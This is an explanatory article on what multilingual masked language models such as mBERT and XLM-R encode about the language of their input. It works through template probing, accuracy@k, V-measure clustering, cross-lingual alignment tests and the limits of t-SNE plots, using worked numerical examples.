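# What multilingual masked language models such as mBERT encode about the language of their input, and how to test it

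## What is a multilingual masked language model, and where could the language of its input show?

A multilingual masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill in hidden words in texts from many languages. Its builders hide some of the words in ordinary text and adjust the network until it gives high probability to those words. The model produces a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each position in a sentence, rather than writing text. People use these vectors to classify documents, search collections or pick out names.

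The best-known example is multilingual BERT, or mBERT, which Google released in late 2018. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design for English, and mBERT applies it to Wikipedia text in 104 languages. A year later, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) presented XLM-RoBERTa, or XLM-R, another multilingual masked language model, which covers 100 languages and was trained on far more text.

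Both models are old for this field. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) report in *MMBERT* that XLM-R had replaced mBERT in practice and was still the standard when they built their own model, which covers 1,833 languages. *MrBERT* (2026) is newer still and was trained on about 6.1 trillion words and word pieces, two thirds of them English. But research on language identity (which language a text is in, as far as this can be recovered from the model) still mostly uses mBERT.

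mBERT receives no label for the language of its input, yet its last layer produces vectors that group strongly by language. The model can also often predict the name of a language when that name is the hidden word. Following one sentence through the network helps explain how this could happen.

### One sentence through mBERT

Suppose mBERT is given the French sentence *Le chat boit du lait* ("the cat drinks milk") with its last word hidden. The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, while rarer ones are split into pieces. The English BERT, for example, splits *flightless* into *flight* and *less*. mBERT has a single vocabulary for all its languages, with 119,547 entries according to both *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) and *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019).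 (Hugging Face's model card, *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, gives 110,000, which does not match the actual list.) The software also adds a marker before the sentence and a separator after it, and replaces *lait* with a mask token. For simplicity, this example treats each French word as one token.

The vocabulary doesn't assign its entries to particular languages. *Load What You Need* (2020) listed the entries used by each of fifteen languages, keeping the tokens that appeared in at least 0.05% of that language's Wikipedia paragraphs. The lists overlapped because names, numbers and punctuation appear across languages. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) gives the example of *DNA*, a single entry used in both English and Chinese. In the French sentence, *chat* shares an entry with the English word *chat*, which has a different meaning.

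Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors:

input(i) = token embedding + position embedding + segment embedding

The token embedding depends only on which vocabulary entry is at position i, and the position embedding only on i. The segment embedding marks whether the token belongs to the first or second passage, because BERT trains on pairs of passages. There is no term for language, so at this stage *chat* has the same vector in a French sentence as in an English one if its position and segment are the same.

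Twelve layers follow, with the same parameters for all 104 languages. For each position, a layer first computes a weighted average over all positions, including that one. The weights come from dot products (sums of the products of corresponding numbers) between transformed versions of the positions' vectors, so the positions whose transformed vectors best match its own get the most weight. The layer computes twelve such averages in parallel, each producing 64 numbers. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

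The mask token starts with the same embedding in every sentence, whatever the language, so any information about French in its vector after twelve layers must come from the rest of the input, here *Le*, *chat*, *boit* and *du*.

Call the final-layer vector at the mask h. For every vocabulary entry w the model stores an output embedding e(w) and a single number b(w), the bias, and it scores each entry as a candidate for the gap:

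score(w) = e(w) · h + b(w)

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(w) = exp(score(w)) / Σ exp(score(v)), where the sum runs over all entries v

mBERT uses the same table for its input token embeddings and its output embeddings, as Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues note in *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020). The models built to mBERT's design in *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) also use one table for both. mBERT's table has 119,547 entries of 768 numbers each, or about 92 million parameters, roughly half of the 179 million that Wu and Dredze count in the whole model.

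The formula also leaves out a step. In the chip maker Cerebras' implementation of BERT, *Source code for modelzoo.transformers.pytorch.bert.bert_pretrain_models*, the final-layer vector passes through one more learned transformation before it is multiplied by the output embeddings. So when Gonen and colleagues describe a last-layer vector taken "right before the multiplication", they could mean either the raw output of layer twelve or the transformed vector, and the two may not be similar.

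Now suppose that *lait* scores 9, *vin* ("wine") 8 and the English word *milk* 5, and that all other entries score too low to count. The probabilities are then about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. *Milk* has the right meaning and is wrong only in its language. The gap between the two translations is

score(lait) − score(milk) = (e(lait) − e(milk)) · h + b(lait) − b(milk)

and h is the only part of it that depends on the sentence. If the model is to prefer *lait* after French words and *milk* after English ones, h has to differ between the two cases in a way that tips the sum. Some trace of language in the vector at a mask is therefore something the task demands. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, reach for a similar explanation when they find that sentences become harder to match with their translations in the last few layers: the model may need more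 language-specific information there to predict the missing word. The algebra leaves the form of that information open. It could be one "French" component that all French contexts share, or thousands of word-by-word adjustments with little in common.

### What the training involves

Training sets all these numbers by trial and correction. The procedure of Devlin and colleagues picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces the token with the mask token at 80% of these positions and with a random token at 10%, and leaves it unchanged at the other 10%, so *my dog is hairy* may become *my dog is apple* or stay the same. The model has to predict the original token at every chosen position, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token (about 0.33 for *lait* above). Since a fifth of the chosen positions show an ordinary token, the model also gets some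 training in predicting from the vectors of visible tokens. In half of these cases, the token it has to predict is the one shown.

BERT's second training task is to predict whether two passages are consecutive or randomly paired, using the final-layer vector of the marker at the front. The training pairs are split evenly between the two.

mBERT uses both tasks unchanged. Pires and colleagues state that it has no marker for the input language and no mechanism that pushes translations towards similar vectors. Wu and Dredze add that its training makes no use of words, sentences or documents linked across languages. Gonen and colleagues are a little more careful, and allow that some parallel text may sit in the training corpora in one form or another. An encyclopedia article that gives a foreign name together with its meaning would be an example. Nobody points such passages out to the model,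 though, and the only regular clue to the language of a hidden word is the text around it.

Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, took a different approach with XLM. One version trains only on predicting masked words. The other also trains on sentences joined to their translations, with words masked in both, so the model can use the French sentence to fill a gap in the English one. *Language Embeddings for Typology and Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2021) describes how XLM also receives the input's language directly, as an embedding added to each word and position embedding. A test that detects the language in XLM's vectors may therefore only be detecting that embedding.

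XLM-R follows XLM closely but drops this label. Conneau and colleagues say that leaving it out helps the model with code-switching, which is text that mixes languages. A sentence half in Hindi and half in English, for example, has no single correct label. The team also chose not to train on translations. They still used language labels to select training text, sorting web text with language-identification software and drawing batches language by language, but they did not include the labels in the model's input.

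| | mBERT | XLM (15-language version) | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Wikipedia, 104 languages | Wikipedia, 15 languages | filtered web text, 100 languages |
| Vocabulary | 119,547 | 95,000 | 250,000 |
| Layers / numbers per vector | 12 / 768 | 12 / 1,024 | base 12 / 768; large 24 / 1,024 |
| Language label in the input | no | yes | no |
| Translated sentence pairs | no | in one version | no |
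| Next-sentence task | yes | no | no |

All three teams had much more text in some languages than in others. To compensate, they raised each language's share of the data to a power below one and rescaled, which favours the small languages. If one language has a thousand times as much text as another, mBERT's exponent of 0.7 cuts the ratio to about 126 to 1, and XLM-R's exponent of 0.3 cuts it to about 8 to 1. Even so, *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* finds that small languages remain underrepresented in mBERT's vocabulary. A difference between two languages in a later test may reflect only this imbalance.

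The larger XLM-R is better than mBERT at applying what it learns in one language to others. When both are trained only on English examples, XLM-R averages 80.9% on XNLI, a test in fifteen languages of whether one sentence follows from another, and mBERT averages 66.3%. This does not settle whether XLM-R's vectors hold less information about the input's language than mBERT's, since a model could encode both language and meaning and still do well on XNLI.

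### Where language could show

One place the language could show is the input itself. A word in Greek letters is almost certainly Greek, and a program that only counted tokens could identify the language of most texts without a neural network. Identifying the language from the input therefore reveals very little about mBERT, because differences in writing systems and vocabulary are enough to do it.

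In the middle layers, the vectors for the two *chats* can begin to differ as the model adds information from the context, which is French for one and English for the other. The token is the same in both, so it cannot cause the difference. This makes shared words a better test than words that only one language uses. The model must be able to choose between *lait* and *milk* using the final-layer vectors.

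The output embeddings, by contrast, form a fixed table with one vector per vocabulary entry, so *chat* has the same vector in French and English sentences. If the vectors group by language, they do so because most entries occur mainly in one language or in a few related ones. mBERT uses the same table for its token embeddings, so a finding about its output embeddings also applies to its token embeddings.

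The language of the input can also show in the model's predictions. The model may fill a gap in a French sentence with a French word, or it may produce the name of the language. Researchers can see the information have an effect only in the predictions. They may be able to read a property off the vectors that the model never uses to make its predictions. A particular sentence may also fail to bring out information that is in the vectors.

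### Three kinds of vector

Experiments on "mBERT's representations" use different vectors, and some use the vector at a mask. A mask has no word of its own, so everything specific in its vector comes from the context, and training has shaped that vector to predict the missing word. In an English prompt for the French translation of a word, nearly all the tokens around the mask are English, but the word to predict is French. Grouping these mask vectors under French therefore means grouping them by the language of the expected answer.

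Other studies take the vector of a visible token. This vector starts as the token's own embedding, and each layer adds to that embedding without erasing it. If such vectors group by language, it may be partly because different languages use different tokens. Gonen and colleagues use mask vectors for their translation prompts and the vectors of random tokens from running text for their other tests, so the two sets of results do not measure quite the same thing.

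A third choice is to average the token vectors over a whole sentence. Pires and colleagues do this, leaving out the front marker and the separator. Averaging makes whatever the tokens have in common stand out. If each vector were a shared part plus a word-specific part, and the word-specific parts were unrelated to one another, an average over sixteen tokens would keep the shared part in full and shrink the rest to a quarter of its usual size. Language is an obvious candidate for the shared part (topic is another), so it should be easier to detect from sentence averages than from single tokens, even in the same model.

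Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, test both the sentence average and the vector of the front marker, which many people use as a summary of the sentence. Devlin and colleagues warn that the marker's vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until further training adapts it to a task. XLM-R also lacks the next-sentence task, which trains the marker's vector in mBERT.

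### Questioning a model with a template

Getting an answer from any of these vectors requires a further tool, but researchers can read the model's predictions directly. They usually do this with a template, which is a fixed sentence with slots for the details of each test item and a mask where the answer belongs. Without any training, the researcher fills the slots, runs the model once and looks at how it ranks the candidates for the mask.

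The method comes from tests of factual knowledge. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested how many facts a model had picked up from its training text. They wrote one template by hand for each of 41 Wikidata relations, such as place of birth, and inserted up to a thousand subjects into each. If the model ranked *Florence* first for the gap in "Dante was born in ___", they counted the fact as known. A few of their items concerned languages. For example, the English BERT ranked *Malayalam* first as the native language of the Indian actor Mammootty.

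A template's wording affects the result. Petroni and colleagues found better and worse phrasings for the same relation and concluded that a template score is a lower bound on what a model has stored. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) supports this conclusion, reporting that a varied set of prompts raised BERT's scores significantly. Gonen and colleagues tried seven templates for translating single words with mBERT. The best began "The word 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE is:", with the mask after the colon. Three others failed completely, including the natural question "How do you say 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE?", which on its own would have suggested that mBERT cannot translate.

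The lower-bound argument covers failures, but successes also need a check, because a model can be right just by predicting a common answer. On the Wikidata relations, the larger English BERT ranked the correct answer first in 32.3% of cases. Petroni and colleagues calculated that a method that always predicts the most frequent answers for the relation would score 22.0%. They also caution that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur together without understanding anything.

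Each mask also holds only one token, so the test excludes words that the tokenizer splits. This excludes many more words in some languages than in others. From a list of 1,016 concepts, Gonen and colleagues could keep 452 English–Spanish pairs but only 42 English–Korean pairs.

### Accuracy@k

A model that ranks the right answer second has done better than one that ranks it ten-thousandth, and plain accuracy treats them alike. Accuracy@k is the share of test items whose correct answer is among the model's k highest-ranked predictions:

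accuracy@k = (number of items whose correct answer has rank k or better) / (number of items)

Petroni and colleagues call the same quantity precision at k, or P@k. Here it is for five invented items:

| Item | Rank of the correct answer | Counts at k = 1 | Counts at k = 5 | Counts at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| C | 7 | no | no | yes |
| D | 12 | no | no | no |
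| E | 200 | no | no | no |
| **Accuracy@k** | | **1/5 = 0.2** | **2/5 = 0.4** | **3/5 = 0.6** |

The score never falls as k grows. In the tests of factual knowledge, BERT's first candidate was right less than a third of the time, but the right answer was among its first ten candidates about 60% of the time and among its first hundred about 80% of the time. The measure ignores how far beyond the cut-off an answer ranks, so items D and E count the same at k = 10, though D missed narrowly and E missed by a wide margin. An average of the ranks includes that distance, but a single very large rank can dominate it. For these five items the average is 44.6, nearly all of it due to E. Gonen and colleagues therefore also average the logarithms of the ranks, which for the invented items corresponds to a typical rank of about 9.

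A token's rank depends on which other candidates are included. Petroni and colleagues ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their models shared, and they removed other correct answers before ranking. Gonen and colleagues excluded the source word in their translation test because mBERT often just repeated it.

What counts as a good score also depends on the candidates. A random ordering of mBERT's whole vocabulary would put the right token in the top ten less than once in ten thousand tries. But a model that could only narrow the answer to a language name, and ranked fifty such names at random, would reach an accuracy@10 of 0.2.

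## Do the final-layer vectors group by language or by meaning?

Gonen and colleagues approached this question through translation. They used their best template, "The word 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE is:", and treated mBERT's ranking of the vocabulary at the mask as a list of candidate translations. Their poster gives the example of translating *nose* into French, where the right answer is *nez*.

Their 1,016 concepts came from NorthEuraLex, a database that covers 107 languages. The team translated from English into eleven of these: Russian, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish, Hebrew, Turkish, Romanian, Korean, Arabic and Japanese. After dropping the words that the tokenizer splits, they had 2,851 pairs. More than half of these are French, Italian, Dutch or Spanish, so the overall scores are weighted towards languages that share English's alphabet and some of its vocabulary.

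The baseline ranked the other vocabulary entries by how close they were to the English word's output embedding.

| Method | Accuracy@1 | Accuracy@10 | Accuracy@100 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest output embeddings | 0.036 | 0.244 | 0.575 | 4,303 |
| Template | 0.449 | 0.703 | 0.845 | 243 |

The template put the correct translation first for 45% of the pairs and ranked it higher than the baseline did for 92%. The comparison at k = 1 is a little unfair to the baseline because it doesn't use the target language. It produces the same ranking for *nose* whether the target is French or Korean, and two different translations can't both come first. This matters less at k = 100, where the baseline reaches 0.575. For more than half of the pairs, the translation is among the hundred nearest of almost 120,000 entries before any of the twelve layers is applied, so the embedding table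 already places many words near their translations.

Gonen and colleagues also split the results by part of speech, but the paper seems to mislabel them. It gives an accuracy@1 of 0.113 for 1,765 nouns, 0.105 for 363 adjectives and 0.039 for 323 verbs, and labels these as results of the template. That makes about 250 correct answers. Even if the template had translated all 400 remaining words correctly, its overall accuracy would be about 0.23, not 0.449. The figures do fit the team's other method, translation by vector arithmetic, which has an overall accuracy@1 of 0.105. So the finding that nouns are the easiest to translate and verbs the hardest probably applies to vector arithmetic, not the template.

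One of the three templates that failed completely, "The translation of the word 'SOURCE' into LANGUAGE is", is meant to elicit the same answer as the best one. The best three all have a colon right before the mask. This may make them more similar to the glossary entries in mBERT's training text, but the team did not test that. The team also mentions no separate set of words for choosing the template, so 0.449 is the best of seven attempts.

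### The clusters at the mask

To find out how the template works, Gonen and colleagues collected the final-layer vector at the mask for every prompt. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. The points formed clear clusters by target language. The researchers suggest this may be why the template produces words in the right language.

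Every prompt is in English, so these groups correspond to the language of the expected answer. But the prompts differ only in the source word and the name of the target language. Every prompt that asks for French contains the token *French*, always in the same position because every source word is a single token. The clusters could partly reflect that one token. A second experiment avoids this problem by using words from ordinary text, which has no language name in a fixed position.

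### Scoring the clusters with V-measure

For this experiment, the team drew random words from transcripts of TED talks in different languages and grouped their vectors with K-means. This procedure places K centres among the vectors, here one for each language. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until the clusters barely change. K-means does not use the language labels, so the team could then check how well the clusters matched those labels.

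They did this with V-measure, which Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, built from two simpler scores. Homogeneity is high if each cluster contains only one language. Completeness is high if each language falls into only one cluster. Both use entropy, written H, which measures in bits how uncertain the label of a randomly chosen item is. With C for the language and K for the cluster:

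homogeneity h = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

completeness c = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

H(C|K) is the uncertainty about the language that remains once the cluster is known, and H(K|C) is the uncertainty about the cluster once the language is known. By definition, h is 1 if there is only one language, and c is 1 if there is only one cluster.

Take four French and four Spanish vectors, and suppose that a clustering puts the French ones together but splits the Spanish ones into two pairs. The cluster always gives away the language, so H(C|K) = 0 and h = 1. The three clusters hold a half, a quarter and a quarter of the vectors, which makes H(K) = 1.5 bits. For a French vector the cluster is certain, and for a Spanish one there are two equally likely options, so H(K|C) is 0.5 bits on average. That gives c = 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67 and V = 0.80. Other clusterings of the same eight vectors score as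 follows:

| Clusters | h | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 French; 4 Spanish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 French; 2 Spanish; 2 Spanish | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 French + 1 Spanish; 1 French + 3 Spanish | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| all eight together | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| eight clusters of one | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

V-measure is not the percentage of items in the right place. In the third row, three quarters of the vectors are with their own language, but the score is only 0.19. The score can also be misleadingly high. In the last row, a clustering that groups nothing scores 0.50 because tiny clusters are always pure. Scores from very different numbers of clusters are therefore hard to compare without a chance baseline.

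On the TED words, Gonen and colleagues measured 80.5% for the final-layer vectors and 35.5% for the output embeddings. The high figure for the final-layer vectors confirms the clustering without using t-SNE or a language name in the prompt. The figure for the output embeddings is limited because a shared word like *chat* has only one output embedding, so no clustering can separate its French occurrences from its English ones. Its final-layer vectors can differ between occurrences, which must account for part of the rise from 35.5% to 80.5%.

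Vectors can still encode the input's language when the V-measure is low. *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning* (2021) describes mBERT vectors that no longer formed language clusters after further training, although a linear classifier could still tell the languages apart.

### How a vector can group by language and still pick the right word

Even if the vectors at the mask group by target language, they must also carry a good deal of information about the source word. If each vector held only the target language, mBERT would give the same ranking for all 429 French prompts, and its first choice could be right for only one of them (or a few, if some concepts share a translation). Over all eleven languages, the best possible ranking of this kind would reach an accuracy@1 of about 0.004, an accuracy@10 of 0.04 and an accuracy@100 of 0.37. The template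 scored 0.449, 0.703 and 0.845.

Vectors can group by both language and meaning. In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, the first for language and the second for meaning, and the first has a range five times as wide as the second.

| Prompt | Vector at the mask | Correct word | Output embedding of that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nose* into French | (5, 1) | *nez* | (1, 1) |
| *milk* into French | (5, −1) | *lait* | (1, −1) |
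| *nose* into Spanish | (−5, 1) | *nariz* | (−1, 1) |
| *milk* into Spanish | (−5, −1) | *leche* | (−1, −1) |

The two French vectors are 2 apart, the two *nose* vectors are 10 apart, and vectors that differ in both language and meaning are √104, or about 10.2, apart. K-means with two clusters would therefore separate French from Spanish, giving a V-measure of 1 against the language labels and 0 against the meaning labels.

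Now let the model fill the gap for *nose* into French. Leaving out the biases, each word's score is the dot product of its output embedding with (5, 1):

- *nez*: 5 + 1 = 6
- *lait*: 5 − 1 = 4
- *nariz*: −5 + 1 = −4
- *leche*: −5 − 1 = −6

After the softmax, *nez* has a probability of 0.88 and *lait* 0.12, while the Spanish words have almost nothing. The language axis adds 5 to the scores of both French words, so the choice between them depends only on the short meaning axis. Even a short axis can strongly favor one word. If the output embeddings had meaning coordinates of 3 and −3, *nez* would score 8 and *lait* 2, and the probability of *nez* would rise to 0.998. The four vectors at the mask would be unchanged, and so would their clusters.

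The final-layer vectors cluster according to the largest distances between them, but a small difference between vectors can still determine which token the model predicts. The prediction depends on the dot products of these vectors with the output embeddings.

### Why training might produce language clusters

To fill gaps well, such as by choosing *lait* over *milk* in a French sentence, a model needs some information about the language at the mask. Wu and Dredze suggest that this may be why they find language-specific details in mBERT.

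The two-axis example shows how much the language axis reduces the training penalty. Without it, the vector for *nose* into French would be (0, 1), *nez* and *nariz* would be equally likely, and the probability of *nez* would fall from 0.88 to 0.44. The penalty would rise from 0.13 to 0.82. This increase is log 2, the added penalty for guessing between two equally likely languages. With 104 equally likely languages, it would be log 104, or about 4.6.

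A single direction shared by all French words is also an efficient way to avoid this penalty. It raises the scores of all French words at once, and every French sentence in the training text helps the model learn it. Without it, the model would have to learn a separate adjustment for *nez*, *lait* and every other French word. This makes a shared direction plausible, but it doesn't prove that mBERT has one.

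The argument is weaker on why language should dominate the distances. In the example, a language coordinate of 2 would already reduce the penalty to 0.15, so raising it to 5 gains almost nothing. A real vocabulary has many more wrong-language candidates for the gap, which makes a larger margin worthwhile. But training rewards only the right scores, and each score is a product of a final-layer vector and an output embedding. A model could therefore get the same scores with a short language axis in its final-layer vectors and a long one in its output embeddings.

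Generative models, which learn to predict the next token, offer a parallel. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a 2025 study, breaks the activity of such models down into learned features and finds a few in the late layers that are active on 50–100% of a given language's tokens. When the researchers set one language's features to zero and added those of another, words of the second language rose substantially in the ranking of possible next tokens. Late-layer language information therefore helps determine the output language in these models, whereas the t-SNE plot of mBERT shows only a correlation.

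Libovický and colleagues propose a different source for the language signal in mBERT: the next-sentence task. Knowing whether two passages are in the same language can help a model decide whether they are consecutive. How much it helps depends on where the random, non-consecutive passages came from. If only 5% of them were in the same language as the first passage, a model that answered "consecutive" whenever the languages matched would be right 97.5% of the time, without understanding either passage. If they were always in the same language as the first passage, this rule would be useless. Wu and Dredze's description of the sampling suggests that the random passages came from the whole multilingual collection, but doesn't quite confirm it.

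The next-sentence task can't be necessary for a strong language signal, because XLM-R was trained without it and a classifier can read the language from XLM-R's vectors almost as well as from mBERT's. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, a 2025 study of document search, also finds that XLM-R disproportionately retrieves documents in the language of the query, which suggests that language strongly affects the similarities between its vectors too.

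The next-sentence task could still make the signal stronger, as Libovický and colleagues suggest when they compare the two models. They averaged the vectors of each language, clustered the averages and compared the clusters with language families. V-measure was 82.4% for mBERT and 69.3% for XLM-R, against 62.1% for a random baseline. (The baseline is so high because the clusters are small, as in the last row of the V-measure table.) But this tests whether related languages lie close together. A model could keep all its languages far apart and still score badly if French were no closer to Spanish than to Korean. XLM-R also has different training text and a different vocabulary, so the gap may have nothing to do with the next-sentence task.

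A cleaner experiment would train the same models with and without next-sentence prediction, changing nothing else. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (Karthikeyan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did this with models trained on two languages each. One language was always "Fake-English", which is English with every character shifted to a different code so that it shares no tokens with the other language. The models were then trained on Fake-English examples of XNLI and tested in the second language. Dropping next-sentence prediction raised accuracy by 1.8 points in Spanish, 1.1 in Hindi and 1.0 in Russian. The same models' gains in Fake-English were only 0.2, 0.8 and 0 points. Larger gains in the second language are what one would expect if next-sentence prediction pushes languages apart, but the effect is small, and results for recognising names were more mixed. The paper also measured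 only how well skills transferred between languages. Computing V-measure on these same pairs of models would answer the question much more directly.

### "Rather than semantics"

Gonen and colleagues write that the vectors at the mask cluster by target language "(rather than semantics)". Their evidence for clustering by language is good, but they have no evidence of the same kind against clustering by meaning, because they coloured the plot only by language and report no matching score for meaning. The TED words couldn't have provided such a score, since the team drew them at random and they are not translations of each other. The template vectors could be used to test for clustering by meaning, because each comes with a source word and the same points could be recoloured by that word.

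A fair comparison would need the same concepts in every language. Because only 42 Korean pairs remained after tokenization, a complete set would have at most 42 concepts in eleven languages, or 462 vectors. Leaving out Korean would allow up to 158 concepts in ten languages. For the eleven-language set, K-means would need eleven clusters to test grouping by language and 42 to test grouping by concept. Recomputing each V-measure with shuffled labels would show how high it gets by chance.

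Showing that each vector is nearest to the average of its own language isn't enough to establish that the vectors group by language rather than meaning. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) used such a measure on 400,000 translated sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaging the token vectors of each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B, a small generative model. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of the sentences were nearest to the average of their own language, and the paper concludes that language dominates content in every layer.

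But this test can indicate grouping by language even when meaning dominates. If the language coordinates in the example shrink to 0.1 and −0.1 and the meaning coordinates grow to 5 and −5, each vector is only 0.2 from its translation and 10 from the other word in its own language, so the vectors clearly group by meaning. Yet each is still slightly closer to its own language's average than to the other's. The test detects a difference between languages even when it is much smaller than the differences in meaning.

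*Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (Gaschi, Plesse and colleagues, 2022) offers a better test, which compares the effects of language and meaning directly. It separates two kinds of alignment between languages. Under weak alignment, the French word *rapide* is the closest French word to *fast*. Under strong alignment, *rapide* must also be closer to *fast* than other English words such as *slow* are. In the original two-axis example, every vector is 10 from its translation, 10.2 from the nearest non-translation in the other language, and 2 from its neighbour in its own language, so it passes the weak test but fails the strong one.

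mBERT does quite well on the weak test. Libovický and colleagues compared 3,000 sentences with their translations in six languages, searching only among the sentences of the target language. With averaged token vectors, the nearest sentence was the correct translation 77.6% of the time, and the eighth layer did best. This would be impossible if meaning had no similar arrangement across languages.

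The strong test is harder to pass, especially in the last layer. Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, applied it to words in translated sentences, searching both languages at once. They report the relative change in the last layer's score after further training on XNLI, which puts an upper limit on the original score. For English and Arabic, mBERT's score rose to 6.65 times its earlier value. A score can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 15% or less. This means that in at least 85% of cases, some other English or Arabic word was closer than the translation. By the same calculation, the large XLM-R started at 3.8% or less. For English and Spanish in mBERT, the limit is about 50%, so language may dominate much less between related languages.

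*Multi-level Distillation of Semantic Knowledge for Pre-training Multilingual Language Model* (2022) includes a t-SNE plot of mBERT's final-layer vectors for 20 sentences in eight languages, with all translations of a sentence in the same colour. Translations did not group together in mBERT, though they did in the paper's own model, which was trained to align languages. This fits the idea that language dominates, but the sample is tiny and the plot uses only the vector of the marker at the front of each sentence. In Libovický and colleagues' sentence search, that vector found the right translation 63.9% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the average of the token vectors.

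*LAReQA*, a 2020 benchmark for search systems that rank answers in several languages together, tested several systems built on mBERT. All of them favoured answers in the language of the question, but a version with question-and-answer training only in English still showed fairly strong alignment between related languages.

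## What can a t-SNE plot show about language clusters, and what can it not?

Gonen and colleagues saw the clusters at the mask in a t-SNE plot, where each dot represents one vector and its colour shows the language. An mBERT vector has 768 numbers and a dot has two, so the plot can't preserve all the distances between vectors. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) give the example of eleven points, which can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions but not on a plane. Their method tries to keep close neighbours together and does not try to preserve larger distances.

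### How t-SNE places the points

The first step turns distances into probabilities. For each vector x(i), every other vector x(j) gets a probability that falls with distance along a bell curve:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x(i) − x(j)‖² / 2σ(i)²) / Σ exp(−‖x(i) − x(k)‖² / 2σ(i)²), where the sum runs over all k except i

The width of the curve, σ(i), differs from point to point. The user chooses a single number, the perplexity, and the software searches for the width that produces it at each point:

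perplexity = 2^H(i), where H(i) = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours t-SNE uses for each vector. If a vector's probability were spread evenly over 30 neighbours, the perplexity would be 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

Take a French vector with three neighbours, two of them French and one Spanish, and a perplexity of 2. The search ends at σ ≈ 1.15, which makes 2σ² about 2.67:

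| Neighbour | Distance d | exp(−d²/2.67) | Probability | Matching distance on the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, near | 1 | 0.687 | 0.728 | 1 |
| French, further | 2 | 0.223 | 0.236 | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 3 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 6.3 |

The second step averages the two directions, so that each pair of the n points has one value:

p(ij) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

The dots y(i) on the plane get probabilities of their own, from a curve with a much heavier tail (Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom):

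q(ij) = (1 + ‖y(i) − y(j)‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖y(k) − y(l)‖²)⁻¹, where the sum runs over all pairs of different points

The last column of the table shows the effect of the heavy tail. Suppose the nearer French dot sits at distance 1, where its weight before normalising is 1/2. Leaving the averaging step aside, the Spanish dot needs about a twentieth of that weight, or 1/40, which it has at a distance of √39, about 6.3. The Spanish vector was three times as far away as the nearest French one in the original space, but its dot is about six times as far away in the plot. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this curve because a plane has too little room for all the moderately distant points. With a bell curve for both the vectors and the dots, these points crowd into the middle and close the gaps between groups.

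Finally, the software moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second set of probabilities matches the first:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(ij) log(p(ij) / q(ij))

This penalty is larger for separating true neighbours than for drawing unrelated points side by side. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which means neighbours drawn far apart, adds 0.23. A pair with the two values swapped adds −0.02, and raises the total penalty only because all the q values must sum to one, which leaves less for other pairs.

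The dots start at random positions near the centre and move a little at each of, say, a thousand steps. For the first 50 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p(ij) by four. This "early exaggeration" pulls groups into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clumps can move past one another.

t-SNE places the points without using the language labels, which only determine the dots' colours. If the French dots cluster together, something in the vectors caused it.

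### Reading a plot of languages

t-SNE usually preserves local groups. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested this on images of handwritten digits with a variant of t-SNE. Guessing each digit from its nearest neighbour gave an error rate of 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the two t-SNE coordinates. A patch of mostly French points in a plot is therefore decent evidence that French vectors mostly have French neighbours in the original space.

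Other features of a t-SNE plot, such as cluster size, are much less reliable. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran the method on small artificial datasets whose true shape they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two came out about the same size, because t-SNE adjusts its measure of distance to the local density of points. So a compact Finnish cluster next to a broad English one doesn't mean that Finnish vectors vary less.

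The distances between clusters on a t-SNE plot are also unreliable. In another test, three clusters of 50 points each stood in a row, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this difference at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the tested perplexities gave a good result. If French lies beside Spanish and far from Korean on a plot, that may reflect the distances between their vectors or only how t-SNE happened to place the clusters.

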